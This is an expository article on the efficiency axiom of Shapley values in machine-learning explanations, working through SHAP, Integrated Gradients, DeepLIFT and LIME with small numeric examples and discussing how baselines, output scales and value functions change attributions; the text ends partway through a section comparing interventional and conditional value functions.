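# The efficiency axiom of Shapley values in machine-learning explanations: why attributions add up and what the sum means

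## What is a Shapley value, and how does it explain a prediction?

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among the people who jointly produced it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, and machine-learning researchers later borrowed it to explain the output of predictive models. A model takes in features, such as a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and returns a prediction. An explanation method based on the Shapley value gives each feature a number, called its attribution, for that one prediction. The best-known such method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

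These attributions add up to the model's prediction minus a baseline, which is usually the model's average prediction. Game theorists call this property the efficiency axiom. Researchers disagree about how much attributions that add up in this way tell a user about the model.

### Dividing a joint payoff

Suppose Ann and Ben run a company. Ann alone would earn 60 a year, Ben alone would earn 20, and together they earn 100. How should they split the 100?

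They could pay each partner what the company would lose if that partner left. Ann would get 100 − 20 = 80 and Ben 100 − 60 = 40, a total of 120, which is more than the company has. They could instead pay each partner what he or she would earn alone, but that uses only 80 and leaves 20 unassigned. In his survey *Advances in Value Theory*, Hart (1990) describes payment by contribution as a long-standing principle in economics and notes that applying it directly generally produces payments that don't add up to the total.

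Shapley's solution is to imagine the partners joining one at a time and to average what each partner adds over all possible orders. If Ann joins first, she adds 60 and Ben then adds 40. If Ben joins first, he adds 20 and Ann then adds 80. Ann's average is 70 and Ben's is 30, and these shares add up to 100.

In general, the participants are called players, and N is the set of all d players. A coalition is any subset of N, including the empty set ∅ and N itself. A value function v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S. In the example, v(S) is the profit that S would make without the other players. The players and the value function together form a game. When player i joins a coalition S, the value changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is called the player's marginal contribution to S. Ben's marginal contribution is 20 to the empty company and 40 to a company that already has Ann. Because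 a player's marginal contribution depends on who is already there, there is no obvious way to divide the profit.

### Four axioms and a formula

Shapley did not simply propose the averaging. He wrote down conditions that a division ought to meet and proved that exactly one rule meets them. Recent papers usually list four conditions, as *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) does. With φᵢ(v) for the share of player i in the game v, they are:

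- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the full group gains over the empty one. In symbols, φ₁(v) + … + φ_d(v) = v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two players who make the same difference to every coalition get the same share. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Null player: a player who never makes any difference gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
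- Linearity: shares in a combined game are the same combination of the shares in the separate games. For any two games v and w and any numbers a and b, φᵢ(a·v + b·w) = a·φᵢ(v) + b·φᵢ(w).

Linearity is the least obvious of these axioms as a requirement of fairness. If Ann and Ben run two unrelated businesses together, it requires Ann's share of the combined profit to equal her share from one business plus her share from the other. Similarly, when a system averages the predictions of two models, each feature's attribution is the average of its attributions in the two models.

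Many texts set v(∅) = 0 and write efficiency as a sum equal to v(N). This works for a company, which makes no profit if nobody works. For a model, v(∅) is the average prediction when nothing is known about the input, which is rarely zero, so the attributions must sum to v(N) − v(∅). Shapley's own list, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives under *Shapley value*, had only three axioms. The first covers both efficiency and the null player by requiring that if the members of some group T account for everything that happens in the game, they share exactly v(T) among themselves.

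The rule that satisfies the axioms is the averaging over orders of arrival. Let the d players enter an empty room one by one, in each of the d! = d × (d − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. Write P(i, π) for the players who enter before i in the order π. Then

φᵢ(v) = (1/d!) · Σ over all orders π of [ v(P(i, π) ∪ {i}) − v(P(i, π)) ].

Many orders repeat the same calculation, because a player's marginal contribution depends on who is already in the room and not on how they lined up. Grouping those orders gives the second form of the formula, a weighted sum over coalitions:

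φᵢ(v) = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where |S| is the number of players in S. The weight is a matter of counting. The members of S can enter in |S|! different orders before i, and the remaining players in (d − |S| − 1)! orders after. Dividing by d! gives, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, the probability that exactly the members of S precede i in a random order. With three players the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single players and 1/3 for the pair. Each coalition size therefore carries the same total weight, one third, and the same holds for any number of players: every size gets 1/d. The grouping also saves a great deal of work. With ten players there are 3,628,800 orders but only 512 coalitions that leave out a given player.

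### From players to features

To explain a prediction, a researcher treats the features as the players. The model is a function f, and x is the particular input whose prediction f(x) needs explaining. A coalition S is now a set of features whose values count as known, while the values of the others count as unknown. Both ends of the game are then easy to state. With every feature known, v(N) is the prediction f(x). With none known, v(∅) is the baseline prediction. Efficiency becomes

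φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − baseline prediction.

The coalitions in between are harder to evaluate because most models need a value for every feature. Two rules for filling in the missing values are common. The interventional value function fixes the features in S at their values in x, draws the other features from a reference distribution regardless of those values, and averages the model's output. The conditional value function does the same, except that it draws the other features from their distribution given the values in S. If someone's height is known and weight is not, the interventional rule may pair a very tall person with any weight in the data, whereas the conditional rule mostly draws weights that tall people tend to have. The two rules agree when the features are statistically independent, as they are in every example below. Otherwise, the choice of rule matters a good deal.

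A linear model gives the simplest case. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, use f = 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, and explain the prediction at x1 = 1/2, x2 = 1/3. Each feature averages zero, so the baseline prediction is 4. Knowing x1 raises the expected output by 2 × 1/2 = 1, and knowing x2 lowers it by 3 × 1/3 = 1, whichever feature is learned first. The attributions are therefore 1 and −1, which sum to zero, and the prediction equals the baseline of 4. Attributions can thus be negative, and they sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, which can be zero even when every feature has an effect.

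For a linear model, replacing one feature's value with random ones and measuring how far the average output moves gives the same two numbers as the Shapley calculation. Earlier general-purpose explanation methods worked this way. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, showed that this method fails for a model that computes the logical OR of two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and randomizing either input alone doesn't change it because the other is enough. Changing one feature at a time therefore gives both features a score of zero, even though together they determine the output.

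Considering every coalition fixes this. With both inputs hidden, the expected output is 3/4, since three of the four possible input pairs give 1. Revealing either input raises it to 1, and revealing the other adds nothing. The feature revealed first is credited with 1/4 and the second with 0, so each feature's average over the two orders is 1/8. The attributions sum to 1/4, which is the difference between the prediction of 1 and the baseline of 3/4.

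### A worked example

A slightly larger model shows all the parts of the calculation at once. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, use

f = x1 + 2·x2·x3,

and explain the prediction at the point (1, 1, 1), where f = 1 + 2 = 3. The three features are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. The first feature acts on its own. The other two act only through their product, so the effect of x2 depends entirely on the value of x3 and the other way round.

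Three features make eight coalitions. For each one, set the known features to 1 and average over the rest, remembering that an unknown feature averages zero:

| Known features | Average of x1 | Average of 2·x2·x3 | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, x3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, x3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

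The values for x2 alone and x3 alone are zero because the product term averages out when only one of them is known. If x2 is 1 and x3 is unknown, for example, the term is 2·x3, which is positive as often as it is negative and averages zero, so x2 appears to do nothing by itself. The term contributes its 2 only when both values are known.

There are six orders in which the features can become known. Each row of the next table follows one of them and records the marginal contribution of every feature:

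| Order | x1 | x2 | x3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The attributions for x1, x2 and x3 are each 1. They sum to 3, which is the prediction of 3 minus the baseline of 0. Feature x1 contributes 1 in every row. Whichever of x2 and x3 becomes known later contributes the full 2. Each is later in half of the orders, so each averages 1.

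The weighted sum over coalitions gives the same answer with fewer steps. The feature x2 can be added to four coalitions. Its marginal contribution is 0 to both the empty coalition and {x1}. It is 2 − 0 = 2 to {x3}, with weight 1/6, and 3 − 1 = 2 to {x1, x3}, with weight 1/3. The weighted sum is 2/6 + 2/3 = 1.

The attributions can also be derived from the axioms, without the formula. By linearity, the game splits into one game for the term x1 and another for the term 2·x2·x3. In the game for x1, the other two features are null players, so x1 gets the whole 1. In the game for the product, x1 is the null player and x2 and x3 are interchangeable, so by symmetry x2 and x3 get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares sum to 2. Without efficiency, symmetry would only require x2 and x3 to get the same number, which could be anything.

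Ann and Ben's two failed schemes fail here too. If each feature's score is the amount by which v drops when that feature alone becomes unknown, the scores are 1, 2 and 2, which sum to 5. If each score is the value of v when only that feature is known, the scores are 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 1. Both sets of scores are correct answers to legitimate questions about the model, but neither divides the 3 among the features.

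### What "efficiency" does not mean

The word "efficient" has several meanings in this literature, sometimes within the same paper. In everyday computing it means fast, but Shapley values are slow to calculate exactly. An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d coalitions, which is more than a million for 20 features. In *Shapley values*, a set of course slides, Covert and Lee (2022) treat the calculation as intractable beyond about 20 features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used "efficient" in the title of their 2010 paper to mean fast, because they had found a way to estimate the values from a random sample of orders. The same paper lists the efficiency axiom, which has nothing to do with running time.

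Economists also use "efficiency" to mean Pareto efficiency, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Hart's survey uses both meanings. It defines efficiency as the requirement that the shares add up to v(N) in games where players can transfer money freely to one another, but for games without such transfers, its efficiency axiom allows only Pareto-efficient outcomes.

The two ideas coincide in superadditive games, where two separate groups never lose by joining forces. Shapley's theorem concerned these games, according to the abstract of *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*. In such a game, v(N) is the most the players can earn however they organise themselves, so dividing all of v(N) among them wastes nothing.

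Prediction games have no such guarantee. In the OR example, each feature alone is worth 1/4 above the baseline, and the pair together is also worth only 1/4. If these values were profits, two players would earn 1/2 in total by working separately, but only 1/4 by working together. Dividing a prediction among features doesn't maximise anything, and the axiom only requires the parts to add up to the stated total. Many machine-learning papers avoid the confusion by calling the axiom completeness or, in the case of SHAP, local accuracy.

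### From Shapley to SHAP

According to *Introduction to the Shapley value* (1988), Shapley's aim in 1953 was to estimate in advance what playing a game is worth. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Explanation methods instead use the rule to assign credit for a prediction that has already been made.

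Statisticians arrived at the same rule more than once while trying to measure how much each variable in a regression contributes to the model's fit, which is hard when the variables overlap. Pintér, in *Regression games*, traces the first use to Chevan and Sutherland, who in 1991 divided the fit exactly as the Shapley value does without recognising it. Stufken pointed out the connection a year later. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, knowingly applied the Shapley value to compare correlated predictors, apparently unaware of either paper. These independent discoveries are some evidence that the division is a natural one, though all of them divided a model's fit over a whole dataset rather than a single prediction.

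Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied Shapley values to single predictions. Their 2009 method retrained the model on every subset of the features, which is feasible only for small problems. Their 2010 paper instead keeps one trained model and averages over the unknown features, and it proves that the resulting contributions are Shapley values. That paper covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A separate 2011 paper covers regression models, which predict a quantity, and their 2014 paper presents a single method for both. Štrumbelj and Kononenko considered the sum rule useful in practice because contributions that always add up to a difference in prediction are already normalised, so a user can more easily compare them across inputs and models.

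Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, at the University of Washington, brought the idea to a much wider public. Their preliminary paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), presents itself as an extension of Štrumbelj's method. A year later Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and argued that six existing explanation methods, some of them with no visible link to game theory, all share one form. Each describes a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature. For SHAP the constant φ₀ is the average prediction, and local accuracy requires

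f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_d,

which is the efficiency axiom with the baseline moved to the other side of the equation.

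## Why must the attributions add up?

The arithmetic of averaging over the orders of arrival makes Shapley values add up to the right total for every model and every value function. Whether an explanation method should have this property depends on what a user wants to do with the attributions.

### The proof

Take any one order in which the features become known, and call them i₁, i₂, …, i_d in that order. Their marginal contributions add up to

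[v({i₁}) − v(∅)] + [v({i₁, i₂}) − v({i₁})] + … + [v(N) − v(N without i_d)].

Every value in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and leave only v(N) − v(∅). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

In the running example, f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at the point (1, 1, 1), when the features are added in the order x2, x3, x1, the value goes from 0 to 0, then to 2, then to 3. The steps are 0, 2 and 1, and they sum to 3 − 0.

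All d! orders have the same total, so their average has it too:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = (1/d!) · d! · [v(N) − v(∅)] = v(N) − v(∅).

A single order is enough for efficiency. Lundberg and Lee illustrate SHAP with one order, in which the features move the expected prediction step by step from the baseline to f(x). Averaging over orders keeps x3 from getting 2 and x2 from getting nothing merely because x3 came later.

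The proof also holds for any values of v on the subsets between the empty set and the full set. Suppose a programming error made v({x2, x3}) equal to 50 instead of 2. The attributions would become −15, 9 and 9, which still sum to 3. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the value function handles missing features sensibly.

### A linear explanation of a nonlinear model

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model in its own right. Its inputs are indicators: zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The explanation model is

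g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d,

where φ₀ is an intercept and each φᵢ is an attribution. They call any method whose explanations take this form an additive feature attribution method. The form alone promises only that the numbers sum to something near the prediction. Local accuracy is the further requirement that g match the model exactly when every indicator is 1.

The explanation is linear in the indicators even when the model is not linear. In the running example, g = z₁ + z₂ + z₃. This formula agrees with the value function v on four of the eight coalitions: the empty one, x1 alone, x2 with x3, and all three features. On the other four, it is too high by 1. For instance, when only x2 is known, g is 1 but v is 0. Local accuracy requires g to match v only on the full coalition.

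The explanation is also not linear in the feature values. The indicator z₂ records whether the model is given x2 = 1, and it can't represent x2 = 2. A user who wants to explain the prediction at (1, 2, 1) has to compute new attributions. The prediction there is 5 and the attributions are 1, 2 and 2. Doubling x2 has doubled the attributions of both x2 and x3, even though x3 hasn't changed.

### Accounting for the whole prediction

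The most common argument for efficiency is that it leaves nothing out. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), a complete accounting of the change in the model's output lets a user read each attribution as a portion of that change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the property a sanity check. They consider it clearly desirable when people use the model's score as a number, not just to pick the top label, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. Suppose a customer's premium is 900 and the average is 600. If the attributions sum to only 180, the customer can't tell where the other 120 of the 300 difference came from.

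This is a good argument, but "everything" here means everything between the baseline and the prediction, which leaves out the model's error. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, consider a model that predicts a building's energy use. If the model predicts 100 units and the meter shows 160, an engineer will want to know what explains the extra 60. Shapley values explain only how the prediction got from the baseline to 100. Applying them to the error f(x) − y, where y is the meter reading, doesn't help, because a fixed y cancels out of every marginal contribution.

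A related argument concerns units. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) puts it this way: completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". There is something to this. Multiply every Shapley value by ten, and the symmetry, null player and linearity axioms still hold, as does the ranking of the features. Only efficiency rules out the inflated numbers. (Whether a user who wants only a ranking needs efficiency at all is a question for later.)

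Attributions can have the same units as the output without adding up. Any marginal contribution is a difference between two outputs, so if the model predicts a price in dollars, the contribution is in dollars too. In the running example, hiding one feature at a time gives scores of 1, 2 and 2, which have the same units as the Shapley values of 1, 1 and 1. Efficiency fixes the overall scale of the attributions.

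The axiom fixes only the net total, so it sets only a loose scale for individual attributions. This weakens Štrumbelj and Kononenko's case for comparing contributions across inputs and models. If the total is 1, attributions of 50 and −49 satisfy the axiom just as well as attributions of 1 and 0. When the total is zero, as in their linear example with attributions of 1 and −1, a feature's percentage share is undefined.

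### Why this prediction rather than the baseline?

Attributions can also be read as explaining why the model's output is f(x) rather than the baseline, so they must add up to exactly the difference between the two. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) draws on research in psychology suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives a student a B+, for example, the natural comparison is with work that received an A−, the next grade up, not with every submission.

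Merrick and Taly make the comparison concrete by choosing a single reference input r. They fill in the missing features with the values from r, and the resulting Shapley values sum to f(x) − f(r). Averaging these values over many references gives the attributions of the interventional value function, with the average of f(r) as the baseline. One of their cases is a rejected loan applicant with a score of 0.28, where a higher score means a greater risk of default. The average over all applicants is 0.14, but over accepted applicants it is 0.05. Someone who asks why the applicant did worse than the people who got loans therefore needs an account of 0.23, and not of 0.14. (The features' shares change as well, which the next section takes up.)

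Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, accept the contrastive reading but object to using the average prediction as the point of comparison. The model may not return the average for any possible input, and in that case nobody who understands the situation would have expected it. In the OR example from the previous section, the baseline is 3/4, but the model only returns 0 or 1.

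Comparing the input with one reference at a time answers part of this objection. The input (1, 1) has four possible references. Against (0, 0), the output differs by 1, and each feature gets 1/2. Against (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the output doesn't differ, and both features get 0. Each feature's average is 1/8, the same as before. Every comparison is now with a real input, but none of them has a difference of 1/4. The 1/4 is the average of one difference of 1 and three differences of 0.

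Such averages can make an important feature look unimportant. Merrick and Taly examined a model of hourly bicycle rentals that predicted 210 rentals for a certain hour. The hour of day had the largest absolute attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Its average attribution was only 3 rentals because large positive and negative attributions mostly cancelled out.

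Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people want an explanation that divides the credit among causes. They borrow an example about a species of beetle whose wings grow longer at certain temperatures if the beetle carries either of two mutations. People prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, which is necessary, rather than by either mutation, which is not. Shapley values partly reflect this preference. Suppose the output is 1 if the temperature is right and at least one mutation is present, and 0 otherwise. When a beetle that has all three is compared with a baseline that has none, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. The mutations together still get a third of the total, whereas a person would probably mention only the temperature.

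### Methods with and without the guarantee

Game theory isn't the only route to a sum that works out. Sundararajan and colleagues obtained one from calculus with Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks and other models with a gradient. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. The method starts at a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the input x, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

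IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The model's output at position α along the line is h(α), where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. By the chain rule, the slope of h is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating that sum from 0 to 1 gives the total of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the same integral equals h(1) − h(0), so the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). This is the telescoping proof with infinitely many tiny steps, except that all the features move together instead of one at a time.

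In the running example with (0, 0, 0) as the baseline input, all three features equal α along the line. The gradient is 1 for x1 and 2α for both x2 and x3. Each averages 1 over the line, so the attributions are again 1, 1 and 1. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that with random baseline inputs, the total becomes f(x) minus the mean baseline prediction, the same kind of total as in SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that any smooth path between the same two points gives the same total, though not the same shares.

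Attributions based only on the gradient at the input need not add up to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the only feature gets no credit. Integrated Gradients gives the feature an attribution of 1, which is the average slope along the path (1/2) multiplied by the path's length (2).

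Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value, a popular refinement, can fail in the other direction. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) take a single ReLU unit that returns x − 10 when x is above 10 and 0 otherwise. At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1, but gradient times input assigns the feature 10.1. The remaining −10 comes from the constant inside the unit, which isn't a feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that gradient times input is complete only for linear models. This is slightly too strict, since the method is also complete for ReLU networks without such constants, whose output scales in proportion to the input, though most networks do have them.

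Shrikumar and colleagues designed their method, DeepLIFT, around a rule they call summation-to-delta, which requires the contributions to each neuron to add up to the difference between its activation and its activation on a reference input. To carry contributions back through the network, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. Each multiplier is an input's contribution divided by that input's difference from its reference value. The multipliers combine from layer to layer much as derivatives do in the chain rule, which preserves the total back to the features.

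Their example is a small network whose output is 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂). With both inputs at 1, the output is 1, and setting either input to 0 doesn't change it, just as with OR. The gradients are also zero. Relative to a reference of (0, 0), the quantity inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, and each input accounts for a drop of 1. The ReLU's own output falls by only 1, half as much, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions. Each input gets 1/2, and the total is 1, which equals the rise in the final output.

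LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) has the additive form but not the guarantee. It hides some of the features, records what the model returns, and fits a linear formula to many such results, giving more weight to versions close to the original input. The fit aims to be good overall and has no obligation to pass through f(x). Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings do not recover the Shapley values. As a consequence, the explanations violate local accuracy, or consistency, or both. (Consistency says that if a feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, its attribution must not fall.)

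The running example shows how a fit can miss. Suppose the weight of a coalition triples with every feature it contains, which is not LIME's exact weighting but favours the original input in the same way. The best linear fit to the eight values is then

g(z) = −1.125 + z₁ + 1.5·z₂ + 1.5·z₃.

With all features present, this formula gives 2.875, not 3. The three attributions sum to 4, but the prediction exceeds the baseline by only 3.

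| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Weighted linear fit | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

The last two rows are calculated correctly. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change at (1, 1, 1), and the fitted formula is the best linear summary under its weights. The only mistake would be to read either row as splitting the 3 among the features.

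### How little the sum fixes

A rule that gives the entire difference to whichever feature comes first in the dataset satisfies efficiency. In the running example, it would return 3, 0 and 0. It also satisfies linearity, because the total of a combined game is the same combination of the separate totals. It fails symmetry, since reordering the columns would change the explanation. It also fails the null player axiom, since the first feature would get the credit even if the model ignored it.

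Efficiency is one equation, and an explanation with d features has d unknowns, so all but one of the attributions can take any value as long as the last one makes up the difference. Efficiency alone determines a feature's attribution only when the input differs from the baseline input in that one feature and the unchanged features get zero.

Some bad divisions are harder to spot than 3, 0 and 0. DeepLIFT satisfies its sum rule, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that it can give different attributions for two networks that return the same output for every input, because the result depends on how each network arranges its calculations. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) builds its method on a similar sum rule and warns that the rule guarantees neither a unique nor a meaningful answer.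 Its counterexample is a model that adds up one term per feature, with the output divided in proportion to the absolute size of the terms. If the terms are 5 and −3, the output is 2, and the features get 1.25 and 0.75. The second feature lowered the output by 3, yet its attribution is positive. Crediting each feature with its own term, 5 and −3, also gives a sum of 2, so efficiency is no reason to prefer it.

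## What total is divided, and among which features?

Whoever computes Shapley values for a trained model has to choose the value function and decide which features count as players. Two people can therefore explain the same prediction with exact Shapley values and get different attributions.

Merrick and Taly illustrate this with a model that decides whom a moving company should hire. The model has two features, whether an applicant is male and whether he or she is a good lifter. It returns 1 for men who lift well and 0 for everybody else. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The table explains why a man who lifts well gets a 1, under four rules for filling in missing features, all of them taken from published methods:

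| Source of the missing values | Baseline | Male | Good lifter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who share the known values | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.472 | 0.50 |
| Any applicant | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.50 |
| Any applicant, drawn separately for each feature | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| All four combinations, equally often | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Every row satisfies efficiency. The first row uses the conditional value function and the second uses the interventional one, so they divide the same total differently. The other two rows are also interventional, but they use artificial applicants instead of the real ones, which changes the total. In the third row, for example, 90% of the artificial applicants are men and 50% lift well, independently of each other, so the average prediction is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

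The model treats its two features alike, but only the last row gives them equal attributions. The second row is still reasonable because nine in ten applicants are men, so being male does little to set this applicant apart from the others.

### The baseline

Merrick and Taly want the user to choose the references deliberately, as part of the question. Their rejected loan applicant from the previous section had a score of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts gets 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each get 0.00 after rounding. Compared with accepted applicants only, recently opened accounts get 0.11 and the other three get 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who saw only the first explanation would conclude that the credit score had nothing to do with the rejection.

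A badly chosen reference distribution can dominate an explanation. Merrick and Taly also explain a model's estimate that a highly educated person has a roughly 0.06 chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. With references drawn from the data, the baseline is 0.24 and marital status gets the largest attribution, −0.10. If every feature value is equally likely instead, the baseline rises to 0.82 and capital gains get −0.79. Like more than 90% of the people in the data, this person had no capital gains. A uniform distribution almost never produces a value of exactly zero, so the second explanation compares this person with an imaginary population in which almost everyone has capital gains.

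With real references, averaging hides the effect of capital gains, much as it hid the effect of the hour of day in the bicycle model. Capital gains get an attribution of −0.70 against the about 4% of references with predictions near 1, but the average over all references is −0.03.

Changing the baseline can also change the division without changing the total. In the running example, f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at the point (1, 1, 1), the baselines (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have a prediction of 0, so the total is 3 in either case. The first baseline gives x1, x2 and x3 attributions of 1, 1 and 1. The second gives them 1, 0 and 2, because x2 is already 1 in the baseline and never changes.

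*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) suggests choosing a baseline so that the explanation covers only features a person could change. For example, a rejected loan applicant can finish high school but can't become younger. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets an attribution of zero.

In lending, the choice of reference applicants can change the main reason a customer is given for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulate an applicant who recently fell seriously behind on payments and is using 53% of the available credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who just passed, the late payments contribute most to the gap in score. Compared with passing applicants who have more similar payment histories and use 27% of their credit on average, the high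 credit use contributes most. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official interpretations of Regulation B, the US rule on explaining credit refusals, describe comparisons both with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants. A lender could therefore follow the guidance and still choose which reason to give first.

### The output scale

Many classifiers can output either a probability p or the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is one half and has no upper or lower limit. Logistic regression adds up its features' contributions in log-odds, then converts the sum into a probability using an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

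Suppose the log-odds are x1 + x2, the input is (3, −2) and the reference is (0, 0):

| Features taken from the input | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 |
| x1 | 3 | 0.953 |
| x2 | −2 | 0.119 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 0.731 |

In log-odds, x1 adds 3 and x2 adds −2 in either order, and the total is 1. In probability, x1 adds 0.453 when it comes first and 0.612 when it comes second, so its attribution is the average, about +0.53. The attribution of x2 is about −0.30, and the total is 0.23. No single factor converts one explanation into the other, because the probability attribution of x1 is 18% of its log-odds value and that of x2 is 15%.

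The two scales agree on the signs here, since anything that raises the log-odds also raises the probability, but the signs can differ when the baseline is an average over many references. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) derives the attributions for logistic regression and for the probit model, which converts a score into a probability with the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Take a probit model with the score 1 + x1 + x2, where the features are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1. At the input (0, 0), both features are at their means, so both attributions are zero on the score scale. But the predicted probability is 0.84, while the average probability is 0.66. The paper's formulas divide this gap into about 0.135 for x1 and 0.048 for x2.

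x1 gets a positive attribution even though its value is average, because learning that value raises the expected probability. It rules out both very low and very high values, and since the curve flattens out near 1, the very low values would have lowered the probability more than the very high ones would have raised it.

Which feature matters most can also depend on the scale. If x2 rises to 0.1, it is the only feature with a nonzero attribution on the score scale. In probability, x1 still has the larger attribution, about 0.14 compared with 0.07 for x2. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports that, on real data, the ranking of the important features also differs between plots in log-odds and in probability.

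A third possible output is the decision itself, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Kumar and Chandran point out that attributions for the decision jump at the cutoff. In their two-feature model, each feature's attribution is 1/2 higher for an applicant who barely passes than for a nearly identical applicant who barely fails.

The software's default settings often determine this choice. According to SHAP's documentation, its explainer for tree-based models uses the model's raw output by default. That output is the log-odds for an XGBoost classifier but a probability for a scikit-learn random forest. A team that compares the two models using these defaults is comparing attributions in different units.

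The value function v(S) averages over missing features, and it can do so before or after converting to the chosen scale, so choosing a scale doesn't fully determine the attributions. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a coalition that leaves the log-odds at either 0 or 4, with equal chance. Averaging the log-odds gives 2. Averaging the probabilities gives about 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. Either 2 or 1.05 can serve as v(S) in log-odds, and the two lead to different attributions.

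### Interventional or conditional?

With a fixed reference distribution and a fixed output, the interventional and conditional value functions both start at the average prediction and end at f(x). Both divide the same total, so we can't use efficiency to choose between them.

Kumar and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, work through the model f = x1 + 3·x2 at the point (1, 1). Both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is α. Someone who knows only that x1 = 1 should expect x2 to be α. The conditional value function includes this expectation, and the interventional one ignores it:

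| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 + 3α |
| x2 | 3 | 3 + α |
| x1, x2 | 4 | 4 |

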